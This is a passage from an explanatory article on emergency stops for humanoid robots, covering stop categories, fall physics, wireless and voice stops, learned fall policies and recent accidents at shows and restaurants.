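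T includes the response time of the safety electronics, the time the machine takes to stop and a margin. A designer measuring T on a new machine does so ten times and uses the slowest result, because a person may approach when the machine is slow to stop. T starts when the sensor reacts, so it excludes human reaction time. If a person has to press a button, the time they take to notice the danger and reach the button must be added to T.

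The calculation so far assumes that the hazard doesn't move. For machines that move towards people, the 2024 edition added a term, S_M, which is the distance the machine covers before it stops. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second, its electronics take 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then slows evenly to a stop over 0.4 seconds. It travels 0.1 metres before it starts to slow and 0.2 metres while slowing, so S_M is 0.3 metres. This brings the total to 1.1 metres plus the allowances, which is a large distance in a kitchen.

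The formula wouldn't be enough for a home kitchen anyway. ISO limits the standard to protecting people aged 14 and over, and excludes anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine, fluids that the machine throws out, and risks from gravity falls. A four-year-old who runs up to a robot holding a pan of hot water is outside the standard for several of these reasons. A robot maker can apply the standard's reasoning in the home but can't use its speeds there.

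### Stops without a wire

A walking robot can't trail a cable to a button on the wall. It can carry a button on its body, but a person may not want to get that close, so makers also offer wireless remotes. A simple remote would send a message when someone presses "stop". If the message got lost, the robot would keep going. A wired machine would have the same problem if its stop button worked by closing a circuit and the wire was cut.

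Safety engineers design wireless emergency stops, like wired ones, so that losing the signal stops the robot. The remote sends a short signal many times a second as long as everything is in order, and the robot may move only while the signals keep arriving. Pressing the stop button either sends a stop message or ends the signals. If the robot receives no signal for a set time, it halts, whether the cause is a press, a flat battery or a thick wall.

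The set time is a compromise. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the remote sends 20 signals a second, that each has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and that the losses are independent of each other. The designer can choose how many signals in a row may go missing before the robot halts:

| Missing signals before a halt | Longest added delay | Added distance at walking speed | False stops |
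|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 s | 0.16 m | About 7 an hour |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.24 m | One in about 14 hours |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 0.32 m | One in about 1,400 hours |

With these numbers, waiting for four missing signals removes nearly all the false stops and adds a delay of only a tenth of a second. On real radio links, however, losses tend to come in bunches, as when someone stands between the remote and the robot or a neighbour's network gets busy. To avoid a false stop during a one-second gap, the robot would have to keep moving for that second without a working stop, and a person can walk 1.6 metres in that time. A false stop on a factory arm wastes a little time, but it could make a two-legged robot fall if stopping cuts the torque, so the maker of such a robot will be under more pressure to set a long delay.

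Wireless remotes also have problems that a button on a wall doesn't. EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian edition of the European version of IEC 60204-1, has separate rules for monitoring the link, using several remotes with one machine, deliberately disabling a remote, and resetting an emergency stop. Disabling is probably the most likely of these to mislead people at home. A remote that someone has switched off to end false stops still has a red button on it, and a visitor who grabs it in an emergency has no reason to think it won't work.

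Musk's 2023 promise that owners could stop Optimus from their phones involves this compromise. To serve as a wireless emergency stop, the phone would have to send a signal constantly, and the robot would halt whenever the phone lost its connection, ran out of battery or was taken out of the house. Few owners would put up with that. A phone that sends a message only when someone taps "stop" would be far less annoying, but it would only be a pause button, because the robot would keep moving if the message didn't arrive.

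## What happens when a walking robot is stopped?

Halting whenever the signal is lost is a good rule for a factory arm, but it caused problems for Digit, a two-legged robot that the American company Agility Robotics makes to move goods in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early Digit whose safety controller was outside the robot. When communication between the two failed, Digit fell over, which created "new risks not previously accounted for".

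In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the fail-passive gap. They mean that a bolted arm stays safe without energy or computation, while a walking robot needs both to stay safe.

Falls already appear in accident records. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events from people working with humanoids into twelve types. The most common type, with 18 events, is a robot falling onto a person. Another 11 events involved a dropped object or tool, and 6 were mishaps during a stop or restart. These counts don't show how many of the falls began with someone cutting the power, or how often robots fall per hour of work.

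### How fast a robot falls

A simple model of a falling robot is the inverted pendulum. It treats the robot as a single heavy point, its centre of mass, on top of a rigid leg that pivots at the ankle. The further the point leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles:

θ″ = (g / l) × θ

Here θ is the lean from vertical, θ″ is how quickly the lean accelerates, l is the height of the centre of mass, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the robot starts at rest with a small lean θ0, the solution is:

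θ(t) = θ0 × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(l / g)

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, starts at 1, rises slowly at first and then grows exponentially. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the time constant τ is 0.30 seconds. A robot that leans 2° when it loses power leans only about 5° half a second later, which a bystander could easily miss. It reaches 30° after about one second and hits the floor roughly a third of a second later.

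A walking robot falls much faster because it is already moving. If the same robot is travelling at 1 metre per second when the power goes, with its centre of mass just past its supporting foot, it tilts to 30° in about a third of a second, which is too fast for most people to react.

The energy released is at most the robot's weight multiplied by the height its centre of mass drops. For a 65 kg robot, that is 65 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 570 joules, the same as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly six metres. Real robots vary widely. The Unitree G1, a small humanoid popular with researchers, is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*. The latest Digit is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, as the Chinese technology outlet behind 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports. Assuming that each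 robot's centre of mass is at half its height, the model gives:

| Robot | Mass | Time to go from 2° to 30° | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 0.9 s | 220 J |
| Example robot | 65 kg | 1.0 s | 570 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.0 s | 1,150 J |

A lighter robot of the same height takes just as long to fall but lands with less energy, so it does less damage. A shorter robot takes slightly less time to fall.

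The model leaves out several factors. A real robot's mass is spread along its body, and a uniform rod of the same height would fall about 15 percent more slowly. A robot that goes limp also tends to buckle at the knees, so it may crumple where it stands instead of toppling. Its gears resist turning, which slows the collapse, and its trunk may come to rest on its folded legs. Walking speed and a heavy load, however, both add energy.

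The calculation also gives little information about injury, which depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the person, how hard the surfaces are, and how much of the robot's weight is behind the impact. It is most useful for estimating how little time there is.

### Three kinds of stop at four bad moments

The stop categories, which work neatly for a factory arm, lead to very different results on two legs:

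| Situation | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: halt, then cut power | Category 2: halt, keep power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mid-step | Falls, usually the way it was walking | Finishes the step, then has to get down before the power goes | Finishes the step and stands |
| On stairs | Falls, possibly down the whole flight | Has to reach a landing or sit on a step first | Stands with its feet on different steps |
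| Holding a load | Drops the load or falls with it | Can put the load down, given time and a free surface | Keeps holding it |
| Leaning over a person | Falls onto the person | Has to straighten up and move away first | Stays above the person, perhaps pinning them |

Category 0 gives a bad result in every row, and stairs make it much worse. If the 65 kg robot fell down a flight of stairs 2.7 metres high, the fall would release a further 1,700 joules. A load can also be a serious hazard. 智东西 lists Digit 5's maximum load as 22.7 kg and its maximum working height as 2.2 metres. If it can lift its full load that high, the load alone would release about 490 joules falling to the floor.

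A category 0 stop may still be justified in some cases. If a robot's hand is crushing someone's arm and its software has stopped responding, removing the torque may be the only way to make it let go.

heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes Digit's Category 1 stop, in which pressing the emergency stop leaves the joints powered until the robot can halt gently without falling over. The power then goes off, so the robot must first reach a posture it can hold without power, which rules out an ordinary standing pose. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes how people in a laboratory can attach the robot to a support harness before switching it off, but harnesses are rarely available in kitchens.

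In the timed version of category 1, a short time limit may cut the power while a properly working robot is still finishing its step, but a longer limit gives a robot with faulty software more time to hurt someone. If the robot is on stairs or leaning over a bed, even several seconds may not be enough for it to move away.

Category 2 looks best in most of the table, but even then the robot can't stop instantly. Ding and colleagues point out that a robot on one foot generally has to put the other foot down first, at a spot that lets it come to rest. Stopping therefore takes longest in mid-step. A faster stop is nearly always safer for a factory arm, but a humanoid that brakes too hard can lose its balance beyond recovery and fall.

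A category 2 stop also ends when the battery runs out. 智东西 reports that Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a charge. A robot left standing after an emergency will eventually need someone to deal with it or a safe way to get down.

### Trusting the part that may have failed

A category 2 stop relies on the balance controller, and someone may have pressed the button because that controller was failing. This is a good reason not to dismiss the emergency-stop standard's ban on category 2 stops, even for humanoids.

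Suppose a tilt sensor drifts and the robot starts to sway. A bystander presses a button that triggers a category 2 stop. The controller now tries to stand still using the wrong tilt reading, and the robot falls anyway. A category 0 stop would also make it fall. Neither stop can prevent this accident, so people can only limit the harm by keeping others out of reach or making the robot softer.

Ding and colleagues tried to find where the safety case for a humanoid fails. They put a Unitree G1 in a partly enclosed work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent stop commands by radio. Engineers can rate the curtain, controller and radio link with established methods. A comparable Siemens emergency-stop circuit without a walking robot ends in a pair of power switches with about 1.5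 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the robot's walking software takes the place of those switches. It runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established its failure rate.

That unrated part accounted for most of the stopping time. Detection, computing and radio together normally took about a tenth of a second. The robot then needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, which gave a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell.

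The team also cut communication in four ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This improves on the early Digit, which fell in such cases. But 12 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 percent. The robot was also carrying almost nothing, and its balance controller was working properly each time.

The engineers tentatively compare this stop to category 1. Unless someone later cuts the power, the stop fits category 2 better, because the robot ends up standing with its motors on.

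Even a controller that is working properly can't stop a robot safely from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues set out to predict when a stop would succeed in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Their G1 robot picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the work area and released it. A separate fallback program was meant to stop the robot at any point in this task by bringing it to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. The researchers recorded the robot's state at many moments, recreated each state in a simulator, triggered the fallback and checked whether the robot fell or hit anything.

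The simulated stop failed from about 35 percent of moments sampled evenly from recorded runs of the real robot. Steady walking was fairly safe, while picking up and putting down the object were the riskiest phases. In most failures, the legs stayed in place and the upper body hit something as the arms returned to their default position, because the fallback program did not account for the robot's surroundings. If a robot were leaning over a person, the same arm movement could hit the person the stop is meant to protect.

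The researchers then trained a neural network to recognise the dangerous moments as they happened. On five new runs of the physical robot, it identified 94 percent of the moments from which stopping would fail, but also wrongly flagged 30 percent of the safe ones. In simulation, a more cautious setting caught over 99 percent of the dangerous moments and raised false alarms on 38 percent of the safe ones. Changes to the robot's joints hardly affected the predictions, but on a grippier floor the share of dangerous moments it caught fell to 75 percent, partly because the robot's feet stuck and it tripped over them while braking.

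SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade, requires evidence about how the whole safety function fails, including its sensors and computers. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 percent meets this standard, which is too generous because that figure describes only simulated moments from one known task. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, more cautiously argue that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but can't by itself supply the evidence needed for such a grade. For now, a learned monitor is probably best used to warn an operator or keep the robot away from positions where it couldn't stop.

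### Getting down before the power goes

If standing takes power and falling is dangerous, one answer is to get the robot closer to the floor. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, can do this. It continuously looks for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company announcement quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. It may also step aside or stand still, depending on the kind of human presence it detects.

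Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a fall releases less energy. Lowering the 65 kg robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres reduces the maximum release from 570 to about 320 joules. Kneeling also puts the shins on the floor, which gives a longer base than two feet. If the trunk can rest on the legs or the joints lock, the robot may be able to stay in place without power, making a true category 1 stop possible.

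Kneeling may take too long. If it took two seconds, someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover more than three metres before the robot was down. The robot therefore has to detect people early, including around corners. It also needs a working balance controller while it kneels, and its knees and trunk move forward into space where there might be a small child.

Agility's stated goal, which it calls cooperative safety, fits these limits. The robot would share a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. Working in close contact with people would be harder. Earlier Digits in the field had an onboard safety computer, a category 1 stop and a handheld control unit, but Agility still kept them behind barriers when they could endanger anyone by moving or falling. Given that history, a promotional video of Digit 5 kneeling is good evidence that the robot can kneel, but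 weak evidence of how often it will do so in time. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

Some designs avoid the problem by being statically stable. Their centre of mass stays above the base without any control, so they stay upright when the power fails. Suppose a humanoid with locked joints has its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and its toes 10 centimetres ahead of that point. It tips over once it leans forward more than about 6°. A wheeled robot with its centre of mass at 0.6 metres and a base that extends 30 centimetres in each direction can tilt about 27° before it tips over. The wheeled robot can use an ordinary red stop button, as long as its arms don't drop and it isn't on a slope. However, wheels handle stairs and high thresholds poorly, which is one of the main reasons for building robots with legs.

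Brakes in the joints help only if the robot is already balanced when they close. If every joint locks in mid-step, the robot topples rigidly from its full height, with stiff arms. Damping is often better, because the joints resist movement without locking and the robot sinks more slowly. Some electric motors can damp the joints somewhat without battery power if a switch connects their windings together. Springs at the knees could also carry part of the weight without power. But brakes and springs add mass, which makes the robot hit harder if it falls.

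Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes the Italian company's Gene.01 robot, which has a skin that senses force, contact and proximity, and a separate safety control system. Touch sensing would be especially useful when the robot is leaning over someone, because cameras often can't see what is between its chest and the person. The robot could at least use touch sensing to avoid pressing harder while it computes how to withdraw. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

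### Learning to fall well

Researchers have recently made good progress in teaching robots to fall with less damage. The first step is to detect a fall early. In Prabhakaran and Grizzle's *Standing Tall* (2025), a two-legged robot predicted falls in real time while standing, with no false alarms. Predicting falls during walking is harder because a normal stride briefly looks like the start of a fall.

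*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a fall predictor with a learned falling routine on a Unitree G1. The predictor checks the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements 50 times a second. In simulation, it gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before impact and misclassified 0.06 percent of stable moments as falls. If those errors were spread evenly, they would cause a false alarm about every 33 seconds. They probably weren't, since the simulated robots were being pushed and tripped, and the real robot raised no false alarms in controlled push tests. A home robot would still need a much longer trial, because every false alarm would make it drop to the floor.

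Once the predictor detects a fall, the second program takes over. It usually pulls in the legs to lower the pelvis and uses the elbows to absorb the impact. Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak force between the robot and the ground was about 1,280 newtons, compared with about 4,040 when the normal walking program kept running and 3,140 when the joints only resisted movement. The head or hands hit the ground in fewer than 1 percent of falls, down from 99 and 56 percent respectively.

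The real-world evidence is more limited. The researchers pushed the robot from several directions, walked it off a 30-centimetre platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second, but they don't state how many falls they measured. The peak impulse, which combines force and time, was 22 percent lower than with damped joints. The much larger reduction in force comes from simulation. The routine also works only on flat or nearly flat ground, and Meng and colleagues say the worst damage often happens on stairs.

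SafeFall protects the robot. Training penalized the program for hitting the ground with expensive parts, and the head and hands counted a thousand times as much as the shins. The score did not account for people. A routine that swings an elbow out to protect a camera could therefore hit a bystander who would otherwise have been out of reach. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar motive: a single broken part takes a commercial robot out of service and costs money.

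Xu and colleagues taught a G1 to fall and get back up, starting from only five human demonstrations. During training, they switched off the simulated motors for up to a second and restored control in mid-fall, much like interrupting a category 0 stop. Getting up unaided is useful after a stumble but would be a serious fault after an emergency stop, because the robot must stay stopped until someone resets it. A maker who installs both an emergency stop and a recovery program has to ensure that the stop blocks the program.

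Learned falling also needs working motors, so it can't help after a category 0 stop, but padding can. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stays flexible in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto the material alone, a 12-millimetre layer cut the peak force by 87 percent. They also made the robot fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. It typically broke within three falls without padding but survived more than 30 with it.

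This study also comes closer than the others to measuring the danger to people. When the team pushed the robot over, padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. In another test, the robot's arm struck a punching bag, and padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. These are worthwhile improvements, and they don't depend on software. But the arm struck the bag at a set speed, without the weight of a falling robot behind it, and a punching bag can't show whether a person's skull or ribs would break. The padded robot also survived tumbling down a long staircase, but that doesn't show that a person in its path would be safe.

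### Choosing the least bad ending

Developers have chosen different safe states, each sensible for the situation they had in mind. The Siemens and Carnegie Mellon researchers bring the robot to an upright stance, while Agility's robot may step aside, stand or sit. SafeFall takes over once a fall is unavoidable.

The goals of a safe stop can conflict. Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot water in a kitchen and a child is a metre away. Standing still keeps the pan level, provided the balance controller works, but the child could walk into the robot. Kneeling makes a later fall less dangerous but brings the pan down to the child's height. Backing away is better than either, unless another child is behind the robot. If the balance controller has already failed, all of these options may end in a fall, and the best remaining choice is to fall away from the child rather than in the direction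 that best protects the robot's cameras.

A robot could choose between them by looking at its surroundings. This would handle more situations well, but the emergency stop would then depend on software that can miss a child behind a pan. A fixed response is easier to test, and people nearby can learn what to expect from it. For the first home robots, a fixed response seems preferable, combined with low weight, padding and a ban on carrying boiling water near children. Even with a fixed response, the robot needs a rule for when to give up on standing and do something else.

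That rule may leave too little time to respond to a fall. The G1 in the Siemens cell needed up to a second to stop even when working properly, and the 65 kg robot in the pendulum model takes about a second to go from a slight lean to 30°. A safety monitor that gives the balance controller its full second may detect a failure only when the robot is already well into its fall. Monitoring the robot's tilt reveals the failure sooner, but SafeFall's average warning of 0.41 seconds leaves little time to choose where to land.

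## Can people nearby stop the robot in time?

A person has to trigger most of the stops described so far, and people react more slowly than a safety relay. In laboratory tests, people waiting for a light with a finger on the only button react in about a quarter of a second. A parent at a kitchen counter is more like a driver surprised by an obstacle, who usually needs a second or more to see it, understand it, decide what to do and brake.

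### From noticing to standstill

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.7 metres from a child's face and starts moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second. It arrives after 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47 seconds. A bystander who needs a second to react would be too late, even if the stop worked instantly. The formula for separation distance leaves out the bystander's reaction time.

The whole delay is a sum of four parts, and the means of stopping mainly changes the second. These are rough estimates in seconds. The last part assumes half a second for the robot to halt, which is within the range that the Siemens engineers measured on a Unitree G1:

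| | Remote already in hand | Shouting "stop" | Button on the robot, two metres away | App on a phone in a pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and decide | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Press, speak or reach | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Detect and pass on the command | 0.1 | 0.4 | Almost 0 | 0.3 |
| Halt the robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 |

None of these methods prevents the first blow. If the robot is repeating a dance move that brings its hand round every three seconds, the remote, the shout and the button all prevent the second blow, though the button does so only narrowly. If people use the phone, two more blows land after the first. If the robot is flailing twice a second, several blows will land whichever method people use.

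People are much better at stopping the robot when the danger develops slowly. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers just over 1.5 metres before someone holding a remote can bring it to a standstill, and just over 2 metres if they shout instead. An adult who sees it heading for a child across the room can therefore probably stop it in time. A late stop also helps when the harm is ongoing, such as when a robot is pressing someone against a wall.

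Speed is the easiest part to change. Halving a robot's speed gives everyone twice as long to react, including people who don't know that it has a stop. A protective stop, such as Digit 5's kneeling, which Tangermann likened to flinching, doesn't depend on human reaction time.

### Who has the stop in their hands

The estimates assume that the person has a stop control and knows how to use it. At a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, in early 2026, three employees were close enough to touch the robot and still struggled to control it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance than usual. One employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more came to help, and all three had to duck its hands. Futurism's *Smashing Plates* describes the first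 employee holding it by the scruff of the neck while searching on a phone.

The robot probably had a faster stop. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) cites Joanna Stern, NBC News's chief technology analyst, who was sure it had a kill switch that the servers couldn't use at the time. An employee who had practised with the switch once might have stopped the robot in a few seconds. The damage was minor, and the robot soon went back to greeting customers.

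Each means of stopping excludes different people:

| Means | Who has it | Who knows about it | A young child | A visitor | Someone pinned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone within reach | Anyone who can see it | May not reach it, or may press it for fun | Can use it if it's on the near side | Needs a free hand in the right place |
| Handheld remote | Usually one person | That person and colleagues | Can't use it | Has to alert the holder | Depends on the holder |
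| Phone app | The owner or staff | People who have set it up | Can't use it | Can't use it | Needs the phone and a free hand |
| Spoken word | Anyone who can speak | Most people would guess it | Can use it if the detector handles children's voices | Can use it in a supported language | Can use it if able to speak clearly |

The button on the body is the best of these for strangers, but they have to approach a robot that may be swinging its arms. A second button on the wall or at the edge of a stage would let people press it from a safe distance.

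Remotes suit shows, where one person is supposed to be watching throughout, but that person may have little training. For *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, 胡 (2026) interviewed a former robot renter in China, who said operators need no licence and quick learners pick up the controls in an hour or two. Zhou Di, an engineer on the Chinese science ministry's expert list, told 胡 that operators may have little practice with the emergency stop, which may also be inconveniently placed.

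A person can also lose the remote. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026), a short news item, describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences robot that kicked away an engineer's remote when it was supposed to be copying human movements. If that remote was an ordinary wireless emergency stop, it would have kept sending its all-clear signal from the floor, and the robot would have kept moving.

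Factory engineers who work close to a moving robot arm often hold an enabling switch, which lets the arm move only while they keep it half pressed. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard, because startled people may do either. With this switch, an operator at a children's show would not have to search for the right button and would have far less to decide. The operator's hand would get tired, and every slip would halt the dance, but these drawbacks seem acceptable during kicks and spins.

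When nothing else works, people grab the robot. This is feasible with a robot as light as the G1, but it puts them within reach of its arms. It would be a bad plan with Digit 5, which weighs nearly four times as much.

### How a robot could hear "stop"

A spoken stop needs no equipment and works from across the room, so it fills several gaps in the table. This makes Musk's 2022 proposal appealing. But the spoken word halts the robot only if four steps succeed.

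A spoken stop command first has to reach the robot's microphones, which are much closer to its motors than to the person shouting. A normal speaking voice reaches roughly 60 decibels at one metre, and a shout perhaps 85. In the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at four metres the normal voice falls to 48 decibels and the shout to 73. If the motors and fans produce 65 decibels at the microphone, the shout is still 8 decibels louder than the noise, but the normal voice is 17 decibels quieter. Indoors, walls reflect some of the sound back, which makes the voice louder but less clear.

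Motor noise is usually worst when the robot is moving fast, which is also when someone is most likely to need to stop it. Several microphones can help by favouring sound from one direction. The robot's software can also use data on what the motors are doing to subtract some of their noise, but this may remove part of the voice.

In the second step, a word detector, typically a small neural network, checks roughly the last second of sound many times a second and scores how closely it resembles "stop". The word is hard to detect because it is short. Voice assistants tend to use longer wake-up phrases, which give the detector more sound to analyse. Accents change the vowel, children's voices are higher, and a frightened person may scream the word in a way that hardly resembles the training recordings. Two people shouting at once can make both words hard to recognise.

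A threshold then turns the score into a decision, and raising it means fewer false halts but more missed commands. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people and televisions near a home robot produce "stop" or something like it 40 times a day without meaning the robot, and that someone really needs to stop it once a month:

| Threshold | Real commands missed | Other speech that halts the robot | False halts per month | Average time between missed commands |
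|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 50% | 600 | 8 years |
| Medium | 5% | 10% | 120 | 20 months |
| High | 20% | 1% | 12 | 5 months |

Few families would accept 20 false halts a day, and a stop that fails one time in five is too unreliable for emergencies. If an accent or a noisy motor makes the robot miss the first shout, it will probably miss the second too, so shouting twice is unlikely to cut a 20 percent miss rate to the 4 percent expected if misses were independent. Each attempt also takes about half a second.

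Better speech recognition would prevent only some false halts. When a parent shouts "stop!" at the dog, the robot may halt even though it recognized the word correctly. To ignore the shout, it has to work out whom the parent meant, and it might then also ignore a real command. A special phrase, such as the robot's name followed by "freeze", would cause fewer false halts, but visitors wouldn't know to use it.

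Finally, the decision has to reach the motors, either through a separate circuit or through the learned policy, which may not comply.

The best compromise is probably to keep the threshold for recognizing "stop" low and limit the harm a false halt can do. If the robot stands still with its power on, and an adult can restart it with a tap, a false halt is only a nuisance. If "stop" cuts the power and the robot falls, even a "stop" meant for the dog becomes dangerous. The robot would still need a red button for when it doesn't hear the command.

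Even with a low threshold, designers must decide whether a stranger's "stop" should count. In a shop or at a show, a heckler could shout it over and over, and a robot that freezes halfway down a staircase is in people's way. But limiting the command to known voices would make it less reliable even for the owner, because voice recognition works poorly on a single short word and a scream sounds unlike the calm voice recorded during setup. It seems better to let anyone stop the robot but restrict who can restart it, so that a heckler could ruin a show but couldn't make the robot do anything else.

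No humanoid maker appears to have published a performance level for a spoken stop, and Musk didn't give one for his. Getting one would be difficult because a broken microphone, unlike a broken wire in a button circuit, wouldn't halt the robot. The robot would detect only silence, as it does when nobody needs it to stop. The maker would have to add a test for this fault, such as regularly playing a sound through the robot's speaker and checking that the microphones pick it up.

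The maker would also have to test for mishearing, which the performance level doesn't cover. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one command in a thousand, the maker needs about 3,000 test shouts with no misses. The result applies only to the kinds of voices, distances and noise in the test, so 3,000 shouts by adult engineers in a quiet laboratory would be very little evidence of how well the detector hears a four-year-old in a kitchen.

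### Accidents at tests and shows

In the recent accidents that drew the most attention, people rarely used a stop in time, and it is often unclear whether they tried:

| When and where | Robot | What controlled it | How it stopped | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from May 2025, factory in China | Unitree H1 | Software under test | Accounts conflict | Date and cause |
| July 2025, test by the company REK | Unitree H1 | A full-body policy that staff had started | Unclear; its crane crashed down | Whether the clip is complete and genuine |
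| 12 November 2025, museum in Xiangyang | A Unitree model | An operator | Unclear | The operator's training |
| December 2025, Tesla event in Miami | Optimus | Possibly a remote operator | It fell over | Whether anyone was steering |
| Early 2026, restaurant in Cupertino | Unnamed model | A preset dance | Three employees held it | What finally ended the dance |
| 21 March 2026, Shaanxi | Probably a Unitree G1 | A preset dance | Handlers pulled it away, but it kept dancing | Whether anyone tried a stop |
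| March 2026, shopping mall in Linyi | One of four humanoids | A preset martial arts routine | Unclear | Why it couldn't break off |
| 1 June 2026, Xinjiang | Probably a Unitree G1 | Staff, according to the parents | Unclear | Cause of the kick |

The first H1 video shows a robot hanging from a frame and lashing out near two workers. heise online's *Malfunction* says the test engineers switched it off before it could hurt anyone. According to Boing Boing (2025), a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it was hanging in the air. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, says that only a complete power shutdown ended the episode and that the robot had knocked over the computer controlling it. If that is right, anyone planning to stop the robot from the computer would have needed another way.

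Lifting a robot off the floor does not reliably stop it either. In July 2025, an H1 belonging to REK, a robot combat company, thrashed while hanging from a crane. Dynamic Business quotes the robot's handler, Cix Liv, as explaining that the team had run a full-body policy while its feet were off the ground. Such a policy steadies the body by pushing against the floor. Without a floor, its corrections have little of the intended effect, and it may respond with bigger ones. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the video of the incident.

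When a robot copies a person's whole-body movements, that person has no hand free for a stop button, so a second person should hold the button. A Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during such a test in December 2025, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

At public shows, most of the people hurt have been children. The best-documented case is from Xiangyang in central China, where a five-year-old girl on a kindergarten trip lost four teeth and needed three stitches. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that the company running the show said Unitree made the robot. 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026) gives the account of the girl's mother, who watched the museum's security footage several times. She said the robot approached under staff control, took two steps forward,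 raised a leg and spun while her daughter was standing still.

If each step took about half a second, the steps gave roughly one second of warning, less than the 1.8 seconds that even a person with a remote in hand needs. The museum also said the operator had misjudged the distance and operated the robot wrongly. A stop controlled by the operator is weak protection against that kind of mistake, because an operator who believes the kick is safe has no reason to stop it.

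In the accident in Linyi, in eastern China, children climbed over a cordon to touch the robots despite repeated warnings. One robot was in the middle of a martial arts routine, and its leg hit a boy. 胡 quotes the rental company as saying that the robot could not interrupt its moves in time after receiving a command. The company has an interest in blaming the machine, but its explanation is plausible for a robot in mid-kick. Cutting the power could also have made the robot fall on the boy.

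In Shaanxi, a robot was performing inside a cordoned-off area when its outstretched arm hit a boy in the face, according to NDTV. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the injury to inadequate safety measures and an AI malfunction. The malfunction is doubtful, because a robot that plays back a fixed dance without checking for people will hit anyone in its way even when it works as designed. Haidilao likewise told NBC that its robot in the Cupertino incident "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that staff had moved it close to a table at a guest's request. This may well be accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means that three people had to restrain a robot that was working properly.

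The Xinjiang robot kicked a boy in the stomach. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, describes the robot performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that, according to the parents, staff were steering the robot and offered no help afterwards.

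Barriers would probably have prevented more of these injuries than faster stops would. A barrier has to stand farther away than the robot can reach or travel during a move, with some margin, and keep children from climbing over it. A manager at an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the park assigns an operator and a safety officer to every show, bans large, fast movements while the robot interacts with children, and clears the crowd before big moves. But the manager said such measures depend entirely on how conscientious each operator is.

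The Optimus in Miami was handing out water bottles when it raised both hands towards its head and toppled backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like a remote operator taking off a headset. If that is what happened, the robot copied the operator's last gesture when it should have detected that nobody was in control and stood still. A fault in the balance controller could also have made the robot fall, so Tesla would need to release the control records to settle the question.

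### What a video leaves out

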